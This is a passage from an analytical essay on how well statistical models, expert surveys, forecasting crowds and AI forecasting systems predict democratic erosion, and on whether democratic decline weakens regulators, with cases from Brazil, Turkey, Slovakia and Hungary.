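A bigger difficulty is that the model gives most countries nearly the same risk. Ferrari (2020), in *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)*, reported that 75% of the risk scores lay between 3.8% and 5.6%, and treated Nicaragua's 10% as high. If the same holds for the 169 countries in a single forecast, about 127 have almost identical scores. At those probabilities, five to seven of the 127 would be expected to undergo an adverse regime transition within two years, and the model would barely help identify which ones.

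The event also doesn't measure how much democracy a country has lost, so correct forecasts can refer to very different declines. Albania counted as one of the five hits in 2017–18 because its score on V-Dem's liberal component index slipped from 0.80 to 0.79, just below the line for a liberal democracy. Togo also counted, after its government banned protests and jailed opposition leaders. The United States fell below the same 0.80 line in 2025, when its score dropped to 0.76 from roughly 0.90 in 2024.

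### The record since 2019

V-Dem's first real forecast covered 2019 and 2020. The ten countries it ranked most at risk were, in descending order, the Philippines, Fiji, Mali, Hungary, Guatemala, Kosovo, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Tanzania. V-Dem estimated a 75% chance that at least two of them would fall.

The list had some early success. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2020* (2020) reported that Hungary was no longer a democracy, the first EU member to lose that status. Mali had a military coup in August 2020. Neither fact by itself shows that a forecast was correct, because a coup is not necessarily a change of category, and V-Dem can change the date of a country's fall when it revises its data. If a later edition dates Hungary's loss of democratic status to 2018, the model forecast something that had already happened.

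The United States was not in the top ten for either period. This was correct for 2019–20, since the country was still a liberal democracy in V-Dem's data at the end of 2020. It fell to electoral democracy in 2025. The latest forecasts on the PART dashboard are for 2022–23, so they don't cover that change.

V-Dem's *Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* project is no longer under active development, according to the notes to its code. The team may still release yearly updates but lacks the resources for more.

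V-Dem still publishes a yearly watchlist of countries close to its threshold for autocratization, a simpler warning without probabilities. The list can identify a slow decline before it passes the threshold, but it may miss a fast one. The United States' score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by 0.10 in 2025 alone, and a drop that large in one year can put a country on the full list of autocratizers without a prior warning. Nord and colleagues named ten new autocratizers in 2026, including the United States and Britain.

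### Forecasts of closing political space

A country can lose a free press or a working parliament without changing category. The Democratic Space Barometer, or DemSpace, forecasts these smaller changes. In *2022-2023 Forecasts*, Beger, Maxwell and Morgan divide democracy into six "spaces": associations, the economy, elections, government, individual rights and information. Each has its own V-Dem index and its own threshold for the size of a one-year change that counts as an opening or a closing. Twelve random forest models, one for openings and one for closings in each space, estimate the chance of at least one such event within two years.

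Of the outcomes these systems forecast, closings in the "governing" space are the closest to AI oversight. The index for that space measures how well legislatures and courts hold the executive to account, including their oversight of the civil service. If that accountability weakened, an AI oversight body would have fewer outside defenders against pressure from ministers, though the body might still do its work well.

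DemSpace can also give a country a high chance of both an opening and a closing. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that the country could move in either direction. The two forecasts together may describe some countries more accurately than a single risk score, but they are harder to act on.

The dashboard gives probabilities and rankings, but not test scores like those that accompany PART. *The Closing Space Barometer*, from a consortium of American democracy organisations called CEPPS, refers readers to a separate methods report for its test scores. CEPPS built a toolkit around the forecasts, with money from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), so that aid workers could plan for crackdowns.

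Machine Learning for Peace, a project at the University of Pennsylvania, used news reports to get warnings faster. Its *Civic Space* describes more than 120 million articles from nearly 350 domestic outlets and 30 international and regional ones. The project tracked 20 kinds of event each month, such as protests, legal challenges and pressure on the media, in 65 developing countries. The OECD's office for innovation in government (OPSI) describes quarterly forecasts covering the following six months.

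| System | What it forecasts | Horizon | Coverage | Last public forecasts or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PART | A fall to a lower regime category | Two years | 169 countries | Forecasts for 2022–23 |
| DemSpace | Large one-year changes in six areas of democracy | Two years | 169 countries | Forecasts for 2022–23 |
| Machine Learning for Peace | Monthly activity in 20 kinds of event | Six months | 65 developing countries | Data to November 2024 |

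Machine Learning for Peace lost its funding in February 2025, when the Trump administration cancelled a Defense Department research programme and dismantled USAID. A warning system that depends on government money can therefore disappear during the kind of political change it is meant to study. DemSpace's latest forecasts predate those cuts, so the cuts cannot be why it originally stopped.

Some evidence suggests that frequently updated news data improve forecasts. *Forecasting Scary Events* found that adding the Pennsylvania project's monthly data and a new modelling approach significantly improved predictions of armed conflict and of US State Department travel warnings. But the State Department also issues travel warnings for disease and natural disasters, so better predictions of them are only weak evidence that the same methods can forecast the erosion of courts or regulators.

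Other researchers have studied institutions more directly. Barcelona School of Economics' *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time* describes a method that compares the meaning of newspaper text with descriptions of events such as coups, evasions of term limits and attacks on judicial independence. The method covers more than 170 countries and, unlike Machine Learning for Peace, is not restricted to the developing world. Djuve's 2025 conference paper, *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, presents monthly forecasts up to three years ahead and compares groups of predictors. It also models four kinds of breakdown separately, which makes sense because the signs of a coming coup may have little in common with those of an elected leader slowly taking over the courts.

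Slow-moving social conditions can still help forecast democracy over longer periods. In a 2021 article in New Security Beat, political demographer Richard Cincotta checked his forecasts of liberal democracy for 2010 to 2020. His method relies on the age of a country's population, since countries with older populations tend to be more democratic. The forecasts did well overall but were too optimistic. West Africa, for example, lost nearly all its liberal democracies, including Mali, which many analysts had thought secure.

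### Does decline follow a usable order?

If institutions usually fail in the same order, early failures could help predict later ones without a complicated model. Sato and colleagues examined V-Dem's episodes of autocratization and found that in democracies, checks by parliaments and courts tend to weaken first, then the media and civil society, and elections last. But Wunsch and Blanchard found no clear sequence of backsliding in newer democracies.

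V-Dem's case histories from 2019 support parts of both positions. In Zambia, attacks on the media and on official checks did a lot of damage before the disputed 2016 election. In Serbia, media freedom and fair elections deteriorated quickly and at the same time. The American scores for 2025 fit the idea that checks erode early and elections late, but the election score was carried over from 2024, so the index could not have shown any other order. The score for Congress also fell four times as much as the score for the courts, and a theory that groups the two together would not capture that difference.

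Even if institutions weakened in a reliable order, knowing that order would not be enough to forecast breakdown. Suppose parliaments weaken in 100 democracies, and ten democracies eventually break down, eight of them after parliament weakened first. The chance of breakdown after parliament weakens is then only 8%. Studies that start with countries already in serious decline can show which institution usually weakens first. To find out how often an early warning is false, researchers also have to follow countries where that institution weakened but no breakdown followed.

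Decline varies in speed as much as in order. V-Dem counted nine democracies that broke down in the decade to 2018, eight of them gradually and only Mali suddenly. Ukraine began to decline in 2010 and was an electoral autocracy by 2012. Serbia took about three years. A two-year forecast based on annual data would leave little time to respond in either case.

### How often decline reverses

Forecasters also need to know how often a declining democracy recovers before it breaks down. In V-Dem's data on episodes of democratic backsliding, democracy survived in ten cases and broke down in 65. The outcome of another 17 was unknown, mostly because the country was still declining at the end of 2022. Democracy survived in only 13% of the finished cases. If it also survived in all 17 unresolved cases, the share would rise to 29%.

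These figures overstate the danger of early decline. A country enters the data only after its decline passes V-Dem's threshold, so any decline that voters or judges stopped earlier is missing. The cases also include coups and fragile states that have little in common with today's rich democracies. A country can also return to democracy after a breakdown.

V-Dem's record shows how hard it is to recognise a recovery as it happens. In 2019 it pointed to Ecuador, where a new president had changed course, and to South Korea, whose democratic institutions had emerged stronger from the crisis over President Park Geun-hye. It also said that the Democrats' gains in the 2018 midterm elections seemed to have reversed the trend towards an unchecked American president. Neither of the apparent American recoveries, in 2019 and 2023, lasted. The country's score was lower by 2020, recovered by 2023 and then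 fell much further in 2025.

### Why rich, old democracies are the hardest cases

Statistical models are fitted to past democratic failures, and rich, old democracies have provided very few. *State of the world 2023* (2024) found that 19 of the 42 countries then autocratizing were "bell-turn" cases, in which decline followed a period of democratization. Because these countries are losing recent gains, their data can help a lot with forecasts for young democracies but not much with forecasts for the United States or Britain.

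The lack of failures also makes a model almost impossible to test. Suppose researchers follow 30 rich, old democracies for 35 years (1,050 country-years) and none of them falls. A model that gave every country a risk of zero would fit that record perfectly, but a yearly risk of just under 0.3% per country would produce the same record about one time in 20. At that risk, one of the 30 countries would fall roughly every 12 years.

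Some inputs make the problem worse because they hardly respond to politics. In the Task Force model, low infant mortality and peaceful neighbours both lower a country's risk, and neither changes when a president dismisses inspectors general. Goldstone and colleagues also classed every member of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as a full democracy. Even bitter polarisation could not move the United States into the high-risk group of partial democracies with factions until Polity had downgraded the country, and by then part of the decline would already have happened.

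The United States fell five points on Polity's scale between 2015 and 2020, a decline too small and too slow to count as an adverse regime change under the Task Force's definition.

PART has more flexible inputs, including hundreds of V-Dem variables that respond to politics. But it uses them with a one-year delay, and the American decline was fast. The data for 2024 put the country well above the threshold for a liberal democracy. To forecast a high risk, the model would have needed to detect signs that a single change of president could erase that margin within a year. The researchers say the model's complexity makes it hard to identify which variables drive a prediction, so officials might not have known what to protect even if the American score had been high.

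PART also cannot forecast decline in China, because it predicts falls to a lower V-Dem category and China is already in the lowest, closed autocracy. Such a fall is impossible whether China abolishes every body that oversees AI or builds the strictest regulator in the world. DemSpace avoids this problem by measuring changes in scores rather than categories, though a country already near the bottom of an index still has little room to fall. Both systems forecast only individual countries, so neither covers the European Union's own institutions.

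Wealth may also predict less once decline has begun. In V-Dem's data on episodes of autocratization, richer countries are less likely to start autocratizing, but wealth is not associated with a democracy's chance of surviving once it has started. Strong judicial checks and long experience of democracy are associated with better odds at both stages. These are correlations, and strong courts may partly reflect a political culture that protects democracy in other ways. They are still a reason to pay more attention to the courts than to national income in the United States, which V-Dem now counts as autocratizing.

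## How well do experts, forecasting crowds and AI systems predict democratic erosion?

People can use information that statistical models lack, such as a president's stated plans or a pending court case. Besides rating American democracy, Bright Line Watch has for years asked political scientists how likely specific events are, and anyone can check their forecasts against what happened.

### Experts forecast twice as many bad events as occur

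In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little checked forecasts of 69 such events from four rounds of the survey. One possible event was violence over disputed election results that killed more than ten people. An average of 254 experts forecast each event. They gave the events a mean probability of about 45%, but only 22% happened. The gap was widest in October 2024, when the experts averaged 44% and 11% of the events happened.

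Little had already argued, with Meng, that experts' ratings of democracy may have become too harsh, so this result fits his earlier position. But he wrote the study with Bright Line Watch, and the findings reflect badly on that group's own surveys.

The experts did well on events they considered very unlikely. For events they gave less than a 10% chance, their forecasts averaged 5%, and 3% of the events happened. Their higher forecasts were much further off. Events they gave a 40–50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time, and events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only 61% of the time.

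Little measured accuracy by mean squared error, which is the same as the Brier score:

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 50% for every event | 0.25 |
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median of all experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

Little compares the experts with someone who always answers 50%, which is easy to beat. Someone who gave every event a 22% chance, the share that actually happened, would have scored 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. Individual experts did worse, and their median only matched it. The comparison is somewhat unfair because nobody knew the 22% in advance, but it shows how much pessimism hurt the experts' scores.

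Taking the median partly cancels out individual errors but not pessimism shared by the whole group, so Little corrected for that separately. He fitted a smooth curve to the 69 events, relating the median forecast to how often events at that level happened. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, only the indictment of Joe Biden's son Hunter occurred. Of the 16 events above 75%, 13 occurred. By subtraction, only about one of the 13 events in between occurred.

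The curve therefore stays low until about 50% and then climbs steeply. In November 2024, the experts' median forecast was a 70% chance that Trump would create a board to review and remove generals, which the correction lowers to 41%. They gave a 50% chance that the Senate would lose its parliamentarian, who advises it on its rules, by the end of June 2025. The correction lowers that to 14%, and she still held the post at the deadline. The correction hardly changes forecasts close to 100%.

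The corrected score of 0.10 is probably too good, because Little fitted the curve to the same 69 events he scored it on. A fairer test would fit the curve to early surveys and score it on later ones. I expect that test to give a worse score, though probably still a better one than the raw forecasts got, since the experts were too pessimistic in all four rounds. The correction also assumes that experts stay equally pessimistic. If they read the study and lower their forecasts, applying the correction would make the results too optimistic.

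Specialists in American politics made the best predictions, with an error just under 0.20, but they still overstated the chance of bad events by almost 20 percentage points. Respondents from outside political science and the quarter of experts who rated American democracy lowest did barely better than guessing 50% every time. Experts who had completed at least ten of the surveys did better than those who had completed one or two.

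### The U.S. Democracy Threat Index

Metaculus is a forecasting site where thousands of people publish probabilities and build up a track record. In December 2025, it launched an index of threats to U.S. democracy with Bright Line Watch (Metaculus, *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, 2025). Bright Line Watch chose 39 indicators in six areas, including election integrity and the rule of law. For each question, forecasters estimate how likely a specific event is to happen in 2025–26 and in 2027–28. One such event is the Justice Department charging a journalist under the Espionage Act.

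Metaculus combines the forecasts for each question into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. The index is the plain average of the 39 probabilities, so the question on suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, has the same weight as the one on an admiral running for Congress. Metaculus set aside $7,500 in prizes for accuracy from 12 December 2025. It set aside another $2,500 for the accuracy of forecasts as they stand on the dates of Bright Line Watch's surveys, so that the crowd can be compared with the political scientists.

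Bright Line Watch reported that 11 of the 37 events still counted for 2025–26 had occurred by August 2026. Four occurred before the launch. The other seven were the five that the crowd had rated most likely and two that it had rated 13% and 7% likely.

The two misses carry Brier penalties of (1 − 0.13)² = 0.76 and (1 − 0.07)² = 0.86, a total of 1.62. Answering 50% to both would have added only 0.50. Even if the crowd had given 100% to the other five events, its average over the seven would be 0.23, not much better than the 0.25 from guessing 50% each time. Over all 37 questions, the two misses add only 0.04 to the average.

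The crowd's final score will depend mostly on the 26 events that had not yet occurred. A question can resolve as Yes on any day, but it normally resolves as No only when the period ends on 31 December 2026. The results so far therefore include only events that happened, and a forecaster who gave every event a 95% chance would score very well on them. In August the crowd gave each of the 26 remaining events less than a 50% chance, so it will score well if few of them happen.

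In both misses, the crowd also failed to notice the news. It gave a 7% chance that a senior military leader would join an election campaign or accept a civilian executive position. Nancy Lacore, the former chief of the Navy Reserve, had already met the criteria by filing to run for the House of Representatives on 20 January 2026, less than six months after leaving active duty, but the crowd was still forecasting the question months later. The crowd gave a 13% chance that a cabinet agency would award a $100 million benefit to a firm that had spent $1 million on a group linked to the president. The Department of Homeland Security had already awarded a contract of that size, without competition, to GEO Group, which had given $1 million to a political committee linked to Trump.

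### AI forecasters against the crowd

In June and July 2026, Bright Line Watch collected forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, three companies that build forecasting programs around large language models, and compared them with the crowd's. Two of the AI systems identified what the crowd had missed. The programs search for evidence, often with several copies of a model working in parallel, and use it to estimate a probability. All three have finished or ranked in the top ten of Metaculus tournaments with hundreds of human and AI entrants.

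| Event in 2025–26 | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joins a campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Occurred |
| An agency awards a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Occurred |
| A state no longer has its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
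| The Justice Department announces a case against a top opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| The administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| The president or an official orders law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

Preseen and FutureSearch cited Lacore's candidacy, which Mantic's explanation did not mention, and FutureSearch also cited the GEO Group contract. Metaculus then resolved both questions as Yes. Cases cited by Preseen and FutureSearch also exposed a flaw in a question about approvals of large mergers. Metaculus annulled that question because its wording misstated the roles of the two agencies that review mergers and depended on information that isn't public.

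On the last four questions in the table, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities because of events that had already happened. Bright Line Watch judged that those events did not meet the criteria. One point of confusion was whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counts as delaying an economic statistic.

If none of the four open events happens by the end of December, the average Brier scores on these six questions will be 0.21 for Mantic, 0.32 for both FutureSearch and the crowd, and 0.38 for Preseen. Preseen's errors on the rules would worsen its score more than finding the two missed events improved it. Mantic would come first mainly because it avoided extreme answers. These six questions are far from typical because the forecasters disagreed strongly about them.

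The crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast agree much more on the questions for 2027–28 (correlation 0.88) than on the open questions for 2025–26 (0.30). Part of this agreement is easy to reach because several of the 2027–28 events have already happened once under this president. Among events that have not, the correlation is 0.65.

Some large differences remain between the crowd's forecasts and those of the AI systems. The crowd gives a 45% chance that the president or another official will tell law enforcement not to enforce a court order in 2027–28, but the AI systems give 11% to 17%. The crowd also expected Bright Line Watch's experts to rate American democracy at 51 at the end of 2026, nine points below their July rating, while Mantic and FutureSearch both forecast 56.

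### AI against professional forecasters

The Metaculus crowd includes many skilled amateurs, but the site also pays professional forecasters with excellent records. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared ten of these professionals with the ten best AI systems from a field of 173. Both teams answered the same 99 questions on politics, business, technology and other subjects, and neither the AI systems nor their makers could see the professionals' answers. On Metaculus's scale, zero means the teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the AI team was less accurate.

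The AI team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the previous comparison, for the second quarter of 2025. The gap had almost closed in a year, and the remainder could be due to chance. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten individually beat every AI system. The AI team was slightly behind on yes-or-no questions, the type used in the Threat Index, and slightly ahead on numerical ones.

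The questions in that tournament had all resolved by May 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones its AI systems used, so the best AI forecasters may now be better than the professionals. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* judged the two groups too close to rank, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

Astral Codex Ten also reports a prediction by the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will never forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people. They argue that chance limits accuracy and that good forecasters are already close to that limit. If they are right, AI could still be useful because it is fast and thorough, as it was with the missed contract.

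### Scoring the forecasts for the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested many of these fears at once. Votebeat, a non-profit newsroom that covers how elections are run, surveyed specialists in election law and administration twice beforehand. In the spring, Rakich (2026) put 26 questions to 37 academics, lawyers and former officials. Between 27 August and 21 September, 31 experts answered the same questions for *31 election experts weigh in on whether Trump will interfere in the midterms* (Rakich, 2026). They chose labels such as "somewhat likely" instead of percentages, so their answers have no exact Brier score.

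Raw Story's *Midterm nightmare revealed that election experts can't shake* (2026), a reprint of the October article, reports that the election experts ultimately expected trouble, such as federal agents interfering with voting, but did not expect many people to lose their vote or the results to be illegitimate.

The feared federal interference in the 2026 US midterms never fully materialised (Huseman 2026, *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*). Voters met small glitches but few major problems on Election Day (Huseman 2026, *After months of anxiety over Trump administration’s tactics, voting runs smoothly*). In the weeks before the vote, however, federal agents had turned up at election offices and pressed officials to set ballots aside (Nissenbaum 2026, *The Trump administration’s threats to prosecute election officials have stoked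 fear*).

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States unlikely to pass new voting restrictions before the election (at least 26 of 31 experts, autumn) | Most legislatures had already adjourned | Safe forecast, little evidence of skill |
| Federal agents likely to interfere with voting (autumn) | No confrontation on Election Day, but agents had pressed election offices beforehand | Too pessimistic about Election Day |
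| Troops or law enforcement likely at or near polling places (27 of 37, spring) | No confrontation, but the Justice Department had planned to send 1,000 monitors | Depends on the definition |
| No significant number of voters shut out (autumn) | Few major problems | Apparently right |
| No congressional or statewide result overturned (31 of 37, spring) | Decisive margins, with legal challenges still possible | Right as of 4 November |

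Overall, the experts were right to doubt the worst outcomes and too worried about Election Day itself, which fits the pessimism Little found. Two of their forecasts concern the weeks after the vote, so election-night reports can't show whether they were right. In the spring, over three-quarters expected Trump to ask the National Guard or federal agents to seize voting equipment after the election. All 37 expected a legal challenge to at least one congressional or statewide result. Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared “Chaos” on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, found that election lawyers still feared aggressive challenges from the administration.

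The score for the forecast about troops or law enforcement can depend heavily on how the event is defined. Using 27 out of 37 experts as a rough stand-in for a 73% probability gives a Brier penalty of 0.53 if the event did not occur and 0.07 if it did. Counting the Justice Department's monitors would make the forecast correct but almost uninformative, because the department had also sent 714 monitors in 2024 and 289 in 2022 (Morris, 2026, *By 30 points, voters oppose sending ICE agents to the polls*).

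A more precise Threat Index question about the midterms is whether at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator will refuse to concede. The experts' forecast was 14% after the correction for pessimism, the crowd's was 17%, and the AI systems' ranged from 26% to 42%, with a median of 37%. If the question resolves as No, the penalties will be 0.02 for the experts, 0.03 for the crowd and 0.14 for the median AI forecast. If it resolves as Yes, they will be 0.74, 0.69 and 0.40.

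Forecasts of who would win were much more accurate. On 25 October, On Point Politics' *2026 midterm election forecast* (2026) gave the Democrats a 93% chance of winning the House and a 78% chance of winning the Senate. They won both, so the forecast's penalties were 0.005 and 0.05. Election forecasters have polls and decades of comparable results, but nobody has a record of how often presidents carry out threats to send agents to the polls.

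A quiet election doesn't prove that the fears about it were baseless. Huseman asks whether the courts, election officials' preparations or a defeat too large to dispute prevented a confrontation. If officials prepared because of the warnings, the warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted. Anyone who forecasts the loss of an AI overseer will face the same problem, because a published warning could prompt legislators to protect that overseer.

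### Objections to the index

Some critics object to who picks the questions. A commenter on Metaculus's launch post called Bright Line Watch a group of left-wing academics who had listed things they expected this administration to do. Metaculus answered that the group has also harshly criticised the Biden administration, and that the index tests its experts' forecasts.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, some of the index's corruption questions include payments to a cryptocurrency linked to the president, a form of corruption that only Republicans have used so far. Including these payments could bias the index against Republicans, but leaving them out would have biased it in their favor.

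A biased list of events distorts the level of the index more than the test of the forecasters, since someone can be well calibrated on slanted questions. The index is therefore least useful for comparing presidents. Metaculus worked out which of the events happened in 2021–24, but Bright Line Watch wrote the questions in 2025 with the sitting president's conduct in mind. Changes in the forecast for a fixed period are more informative. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast level of the index for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then settled at 39%.

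Better drafting can reduce the problem of vague resolution criteria. Besides annulling the merger question, Metaculus mistakenly resolved as Yes a question about deploying troops in American cities, then annulled and relaunched it. The questions also mostly record attempts, which may not succeed. If the Justice Department announces a case against a leading Democrat in 2027–28, experts put the chance of charges at 79% but the chance of a conviction by 2030 at only 7%.

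The shortage of independent events is harder to fix. Many of the 37 outcomes depend on one president and one Justice Department, so a single policy change could settle several questions at once. As a rough guide, n outcomes with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 37 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about eight. The true correlation is unknown, and Little gave the same reason for not putting a margin of error on his results. Even the complete results in January 2027 will be only weak evidence of whether a forecaster is skilled or lucky.

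### Do any of the questions concern regulators?

None of the democratic principles that Bright Line Watch lists for the index covers the staff, budget or independence of regulators, or mentions AI. The annulled merger question came closest because it involved the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The question about economic statistics is about whether politicians interfere with an agency's findings, which resembles one way an AI overseer could lose its independence.

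In November 2024, Bright Line Watch also asked its experts whether the administration would fire tens of thousands of civil servants and whether it would use the communications regulator to challenge a broadcaster's licence. Those questions concern a regulator's capacity and its misuse, but they are little help in judging the risk to any particular AI overseer.

We can therefore only guess how well these forecasters would do on AI oversight. Astral Codex Ten asked two of the AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, with checks on data centres. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. The blog's author did not accept these estimates, partly because AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than proven general forecasters.

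Trying AI forecasts would at least be cheap. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for a FutureSearch forecast that took five minutes. At that price, forecasting eight kinds of loss for overseers in the United States, China, the European Union, Britain and South Korea would cost $320 a round. Someone would also have to write 40 questions precise enough to score.

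## Does democratic decline weaken regulators?

Forecasts of democratic decline can help predict the loss of AI oversight only if decline tends to weaken regulators. AI regulators are too new for us to test this, so the evidence has to come from fields with longer records, such as forest protection, competition law and central banking.

Research on the question is fairly recent. In *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration* (2021), Bauer, Peters and colleagues noted that most work on backsliding had dealt with elections, courts and the media and neglected the civil service. They describe three ways a populist government can treat its officials: sideline them in favour of loyalists, ignore them, or use them. Ignoring them can backfire, because officials who get no instructions may end up running the government themselves.

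Bauer and colleagues identify five ways a government can try to control an agency. It can centralise the structure of the administration, cut the agency's money and staff, replace its people, put pressure on its norms of neutrality, and reduce its accountability to parliament, the press and the public. These methods can work without changing the agency's legal duties. Their effects are clearest in Brazil, where satellites record illegal forest clearing whether or not anyone punishes it.

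### Brazil's forest inspectors

IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency, issues notices to people who clear forest illegally. It can fine them, seize their equipment or place an embargo on the land, which bans them from farming it. Jair Bolsonaro, president from 2019 to 2022, dismissed this work as an "industry of fines". *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* (Nunes, Soares-Filho and colleagues, 2024) compiles the agency's records for the Amazon from 2000 to 2020.

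The government first used political appointments. It put outsiders, mostly military personnel, in charge of the environmental agencies and replaced many experienced leaders of field operations with people who had no background in enforcement. Enforcement then fell by almost every measure, while deforestation rose.

| Enforcement in the Amazon | 2019–20 compared with the 2012–18 yearly average |
|---|---|
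| Notices for illegal clearing | Down 44%, from 4,600 a year to 2,600 |
| Seizures or destruction of equipment | Down 55% |
| Land embargoes | Down 59% |
| Fines paid | Down 85% |

Budget cuts are harder to interpret. Mongabay's *Government inaction sees 98% of deforestation alerts go unpunished in Brazil* (2022) reports cuts of 9.8% in 2020 and 27.4% in 2021, about 35% in all. Yet total federal spending on enforcement in the Amazon more than tripled in 2019 and 2020, because the government put the army in charge of field operations. The average cost of a notice rose from $3,800 to $42,100 by 2020. Anyone who tracked only total spending would have thought enforcement was getting stronger.

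A new conciliation procedure did as much damage as the cuts. From 2019, offenders could have a hearing before paying a fine, but The Brazilian Report found that the agency held only five hearings in the first two years. By 2021, nearly 99,000 cases were waiting for a decision, and a single official was responsible for final appeals. Fines can expire after five years without action, so offenders can avoid paying if the delay is long enough.

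The government also tried to discredit official data. In 2019, Bolsonaro disputed satellite figures showing a steep rise in deforestation, and the head of the space research institute that produced them lost his job. The institute kept publishing, so outsiders could still see that deforestation was rising as notices fell. Nobody has a comparable outside record of what AI companies' unreleased models can do.

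### Was political decline the cause?

In Brazil, enforcement collapsed under Bolsonaro and recovered after his defeat. Nord and colleagues date the country's democratic recovery to about the same time, 2023. This timing is consistent with democratic decline weakening regulators, but there are other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is the pandemic. IBAMA, Brazil's environmental agency, blamed it for the missing hearings, and Pesquisa FAPESP's *Weakened legislation* reports that fines in the Amazon were 72% lower in August 2020 than in March. But the decline began before the pandemic. Figures from Nunes and colleagues imply roughly 3,200 notices in 2019, about 30% below the 2012–18 average.

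IBAMA had also lost a quarter of its field inspectors before Bolsonaro took office, going from 1,311 in 2010 to 965 in 2016. By 2020 it had 691. If notices had fallen only in proportion to staff after 2016, IBAMA would have issued about 3,300 a year in 2019–20 instead of 2,600. On that rough estimate, the loss of inspectors could account for up to two-thirds of the drop in notices.

The recovery suggests that the true share was smaller. In 2023, under President Lula da Silva, notices and sanctions more than doubled from their average over the previous four years, and deforestation alerts fell by 43% from 2022. The agency had not doubled its staff. Brasil de Fato (2025) counted 630 federal environmental inspectors in 2021 and only 771 in June 2025. The will to enforce the law returned within months, but the agency still lacked much of its capacity more than two years later.

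Bolsonaro was open about his unwillingness to enforce environmental rules. The Brazilian Report says he boasted at an event in January 2022 of cutting environmental fines by 80%. Notices fell by less than that in his first two years, though he may have been counting something else.

More than 600 IBAMA staff objected in an open letter to the vice-president, leaders of Congress and the head of the Supreme Court, according to *Resilience of environmental policy amidst the rise of conservative populism*. The number of notices still stayed low. *A model of bureaucratic capacities against democratic backsliding* (2026) attributes an agency's ability to contest political attacks partly to its control of strategic resources that others in government lack. An AI testing centre's specialists might be such a resource, but they can leave for industry more easily than forest inspectors can.

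### Independence, scrutiny and favours

Turkey's central bank lost its legal independence in 2018, when a decree gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint the bank's governor and removed the guarantee of a five-year term. He dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the third two days after the bank sharply raised interest rates. The bank then cut rates while prices were climbing, and official inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Energy costs and the war in Ukraine also pushed prices up, so the dismissals explain only part of the inflation.

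A central bank's legal protection can differ from its real independence. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti compared up to 72 countries in 1992 and found that stronger legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better guide to independence. For AI overseers, too, actual dismissals may be more informative than the length of a director's legal term.

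A government can also abolish an independent body. In Slovakia, Robert Fico's government dismantled anti-corruption bodies and weakened the criminal law on corruption. *Rule of Law* (Freund, 2026) reports that no new case of high-level corruption came to light in 2025. Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament who wants the EU to withhold money from Slovakia, was summarizing the European Commission's findings. With anti-corruption bodies dismantled and the law weakened, the lack of new cases is not evidence that Slovak officials had become honest.

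Hungary shows how *favours to allied firms* and *weak legislative scrutiny* can affect a regulator whose powers are growing. Viktor Orbán governed the country for 16 years, until his party lost the election of April 2026. Under Hungarian law, the government can declare a merger to be of national strategic importance, which exempts the companies from notifying the competition authority. By the government's own count, it had done this 21 times by December 2018 (Government Communication Centre, 2018). The most recent of those 21 declarations let a foundation bring together hundreds of pro-government media outlets.

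CEE Legal Matters' *Walking a Fine Line* quotes an argument for the clause, that competition law everywhere must sometimes give way to other public interests. That is true, and 21 exemptions alone don't prove favouritism. To test for it, researchers would have to compare the politics of companies that did and didn't receive an exemption.

Meanwhile, the competition authority's power to fine companies grew. Parliament raised the maximum fine from 10% to 13% of a company's turnover in 2023, and a government decree raised it to 15% in 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2024*. The government issued that decree under emergency powers that let it override acts of parliament, so it could also have weakened the authority without a parliamentary vote.

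Stronger powers do little to protect the public if officials use them selectively. Daily News Hungary's *How Orbán distorts competition in Hungary* reports one official's allegation that superiors stopped investigations of firms with government ties, while foreign chains such as Aldi faced huge penalties for trivial breaches. If the allegation is correct, enforcement would look healthy from total fines, and only a breakdown by company would show the problem.

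*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws on disinformation, similarly concludes that legal powers don't by themselves indicate enforcement capacity. It recommends recording when a country set up a dedicated enforcement unit, along with the unit's staff, funding, caseload and published outcomes. Even these records can mislead, because countries with strong administrations report more of what they do.

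### Evidence from many countries

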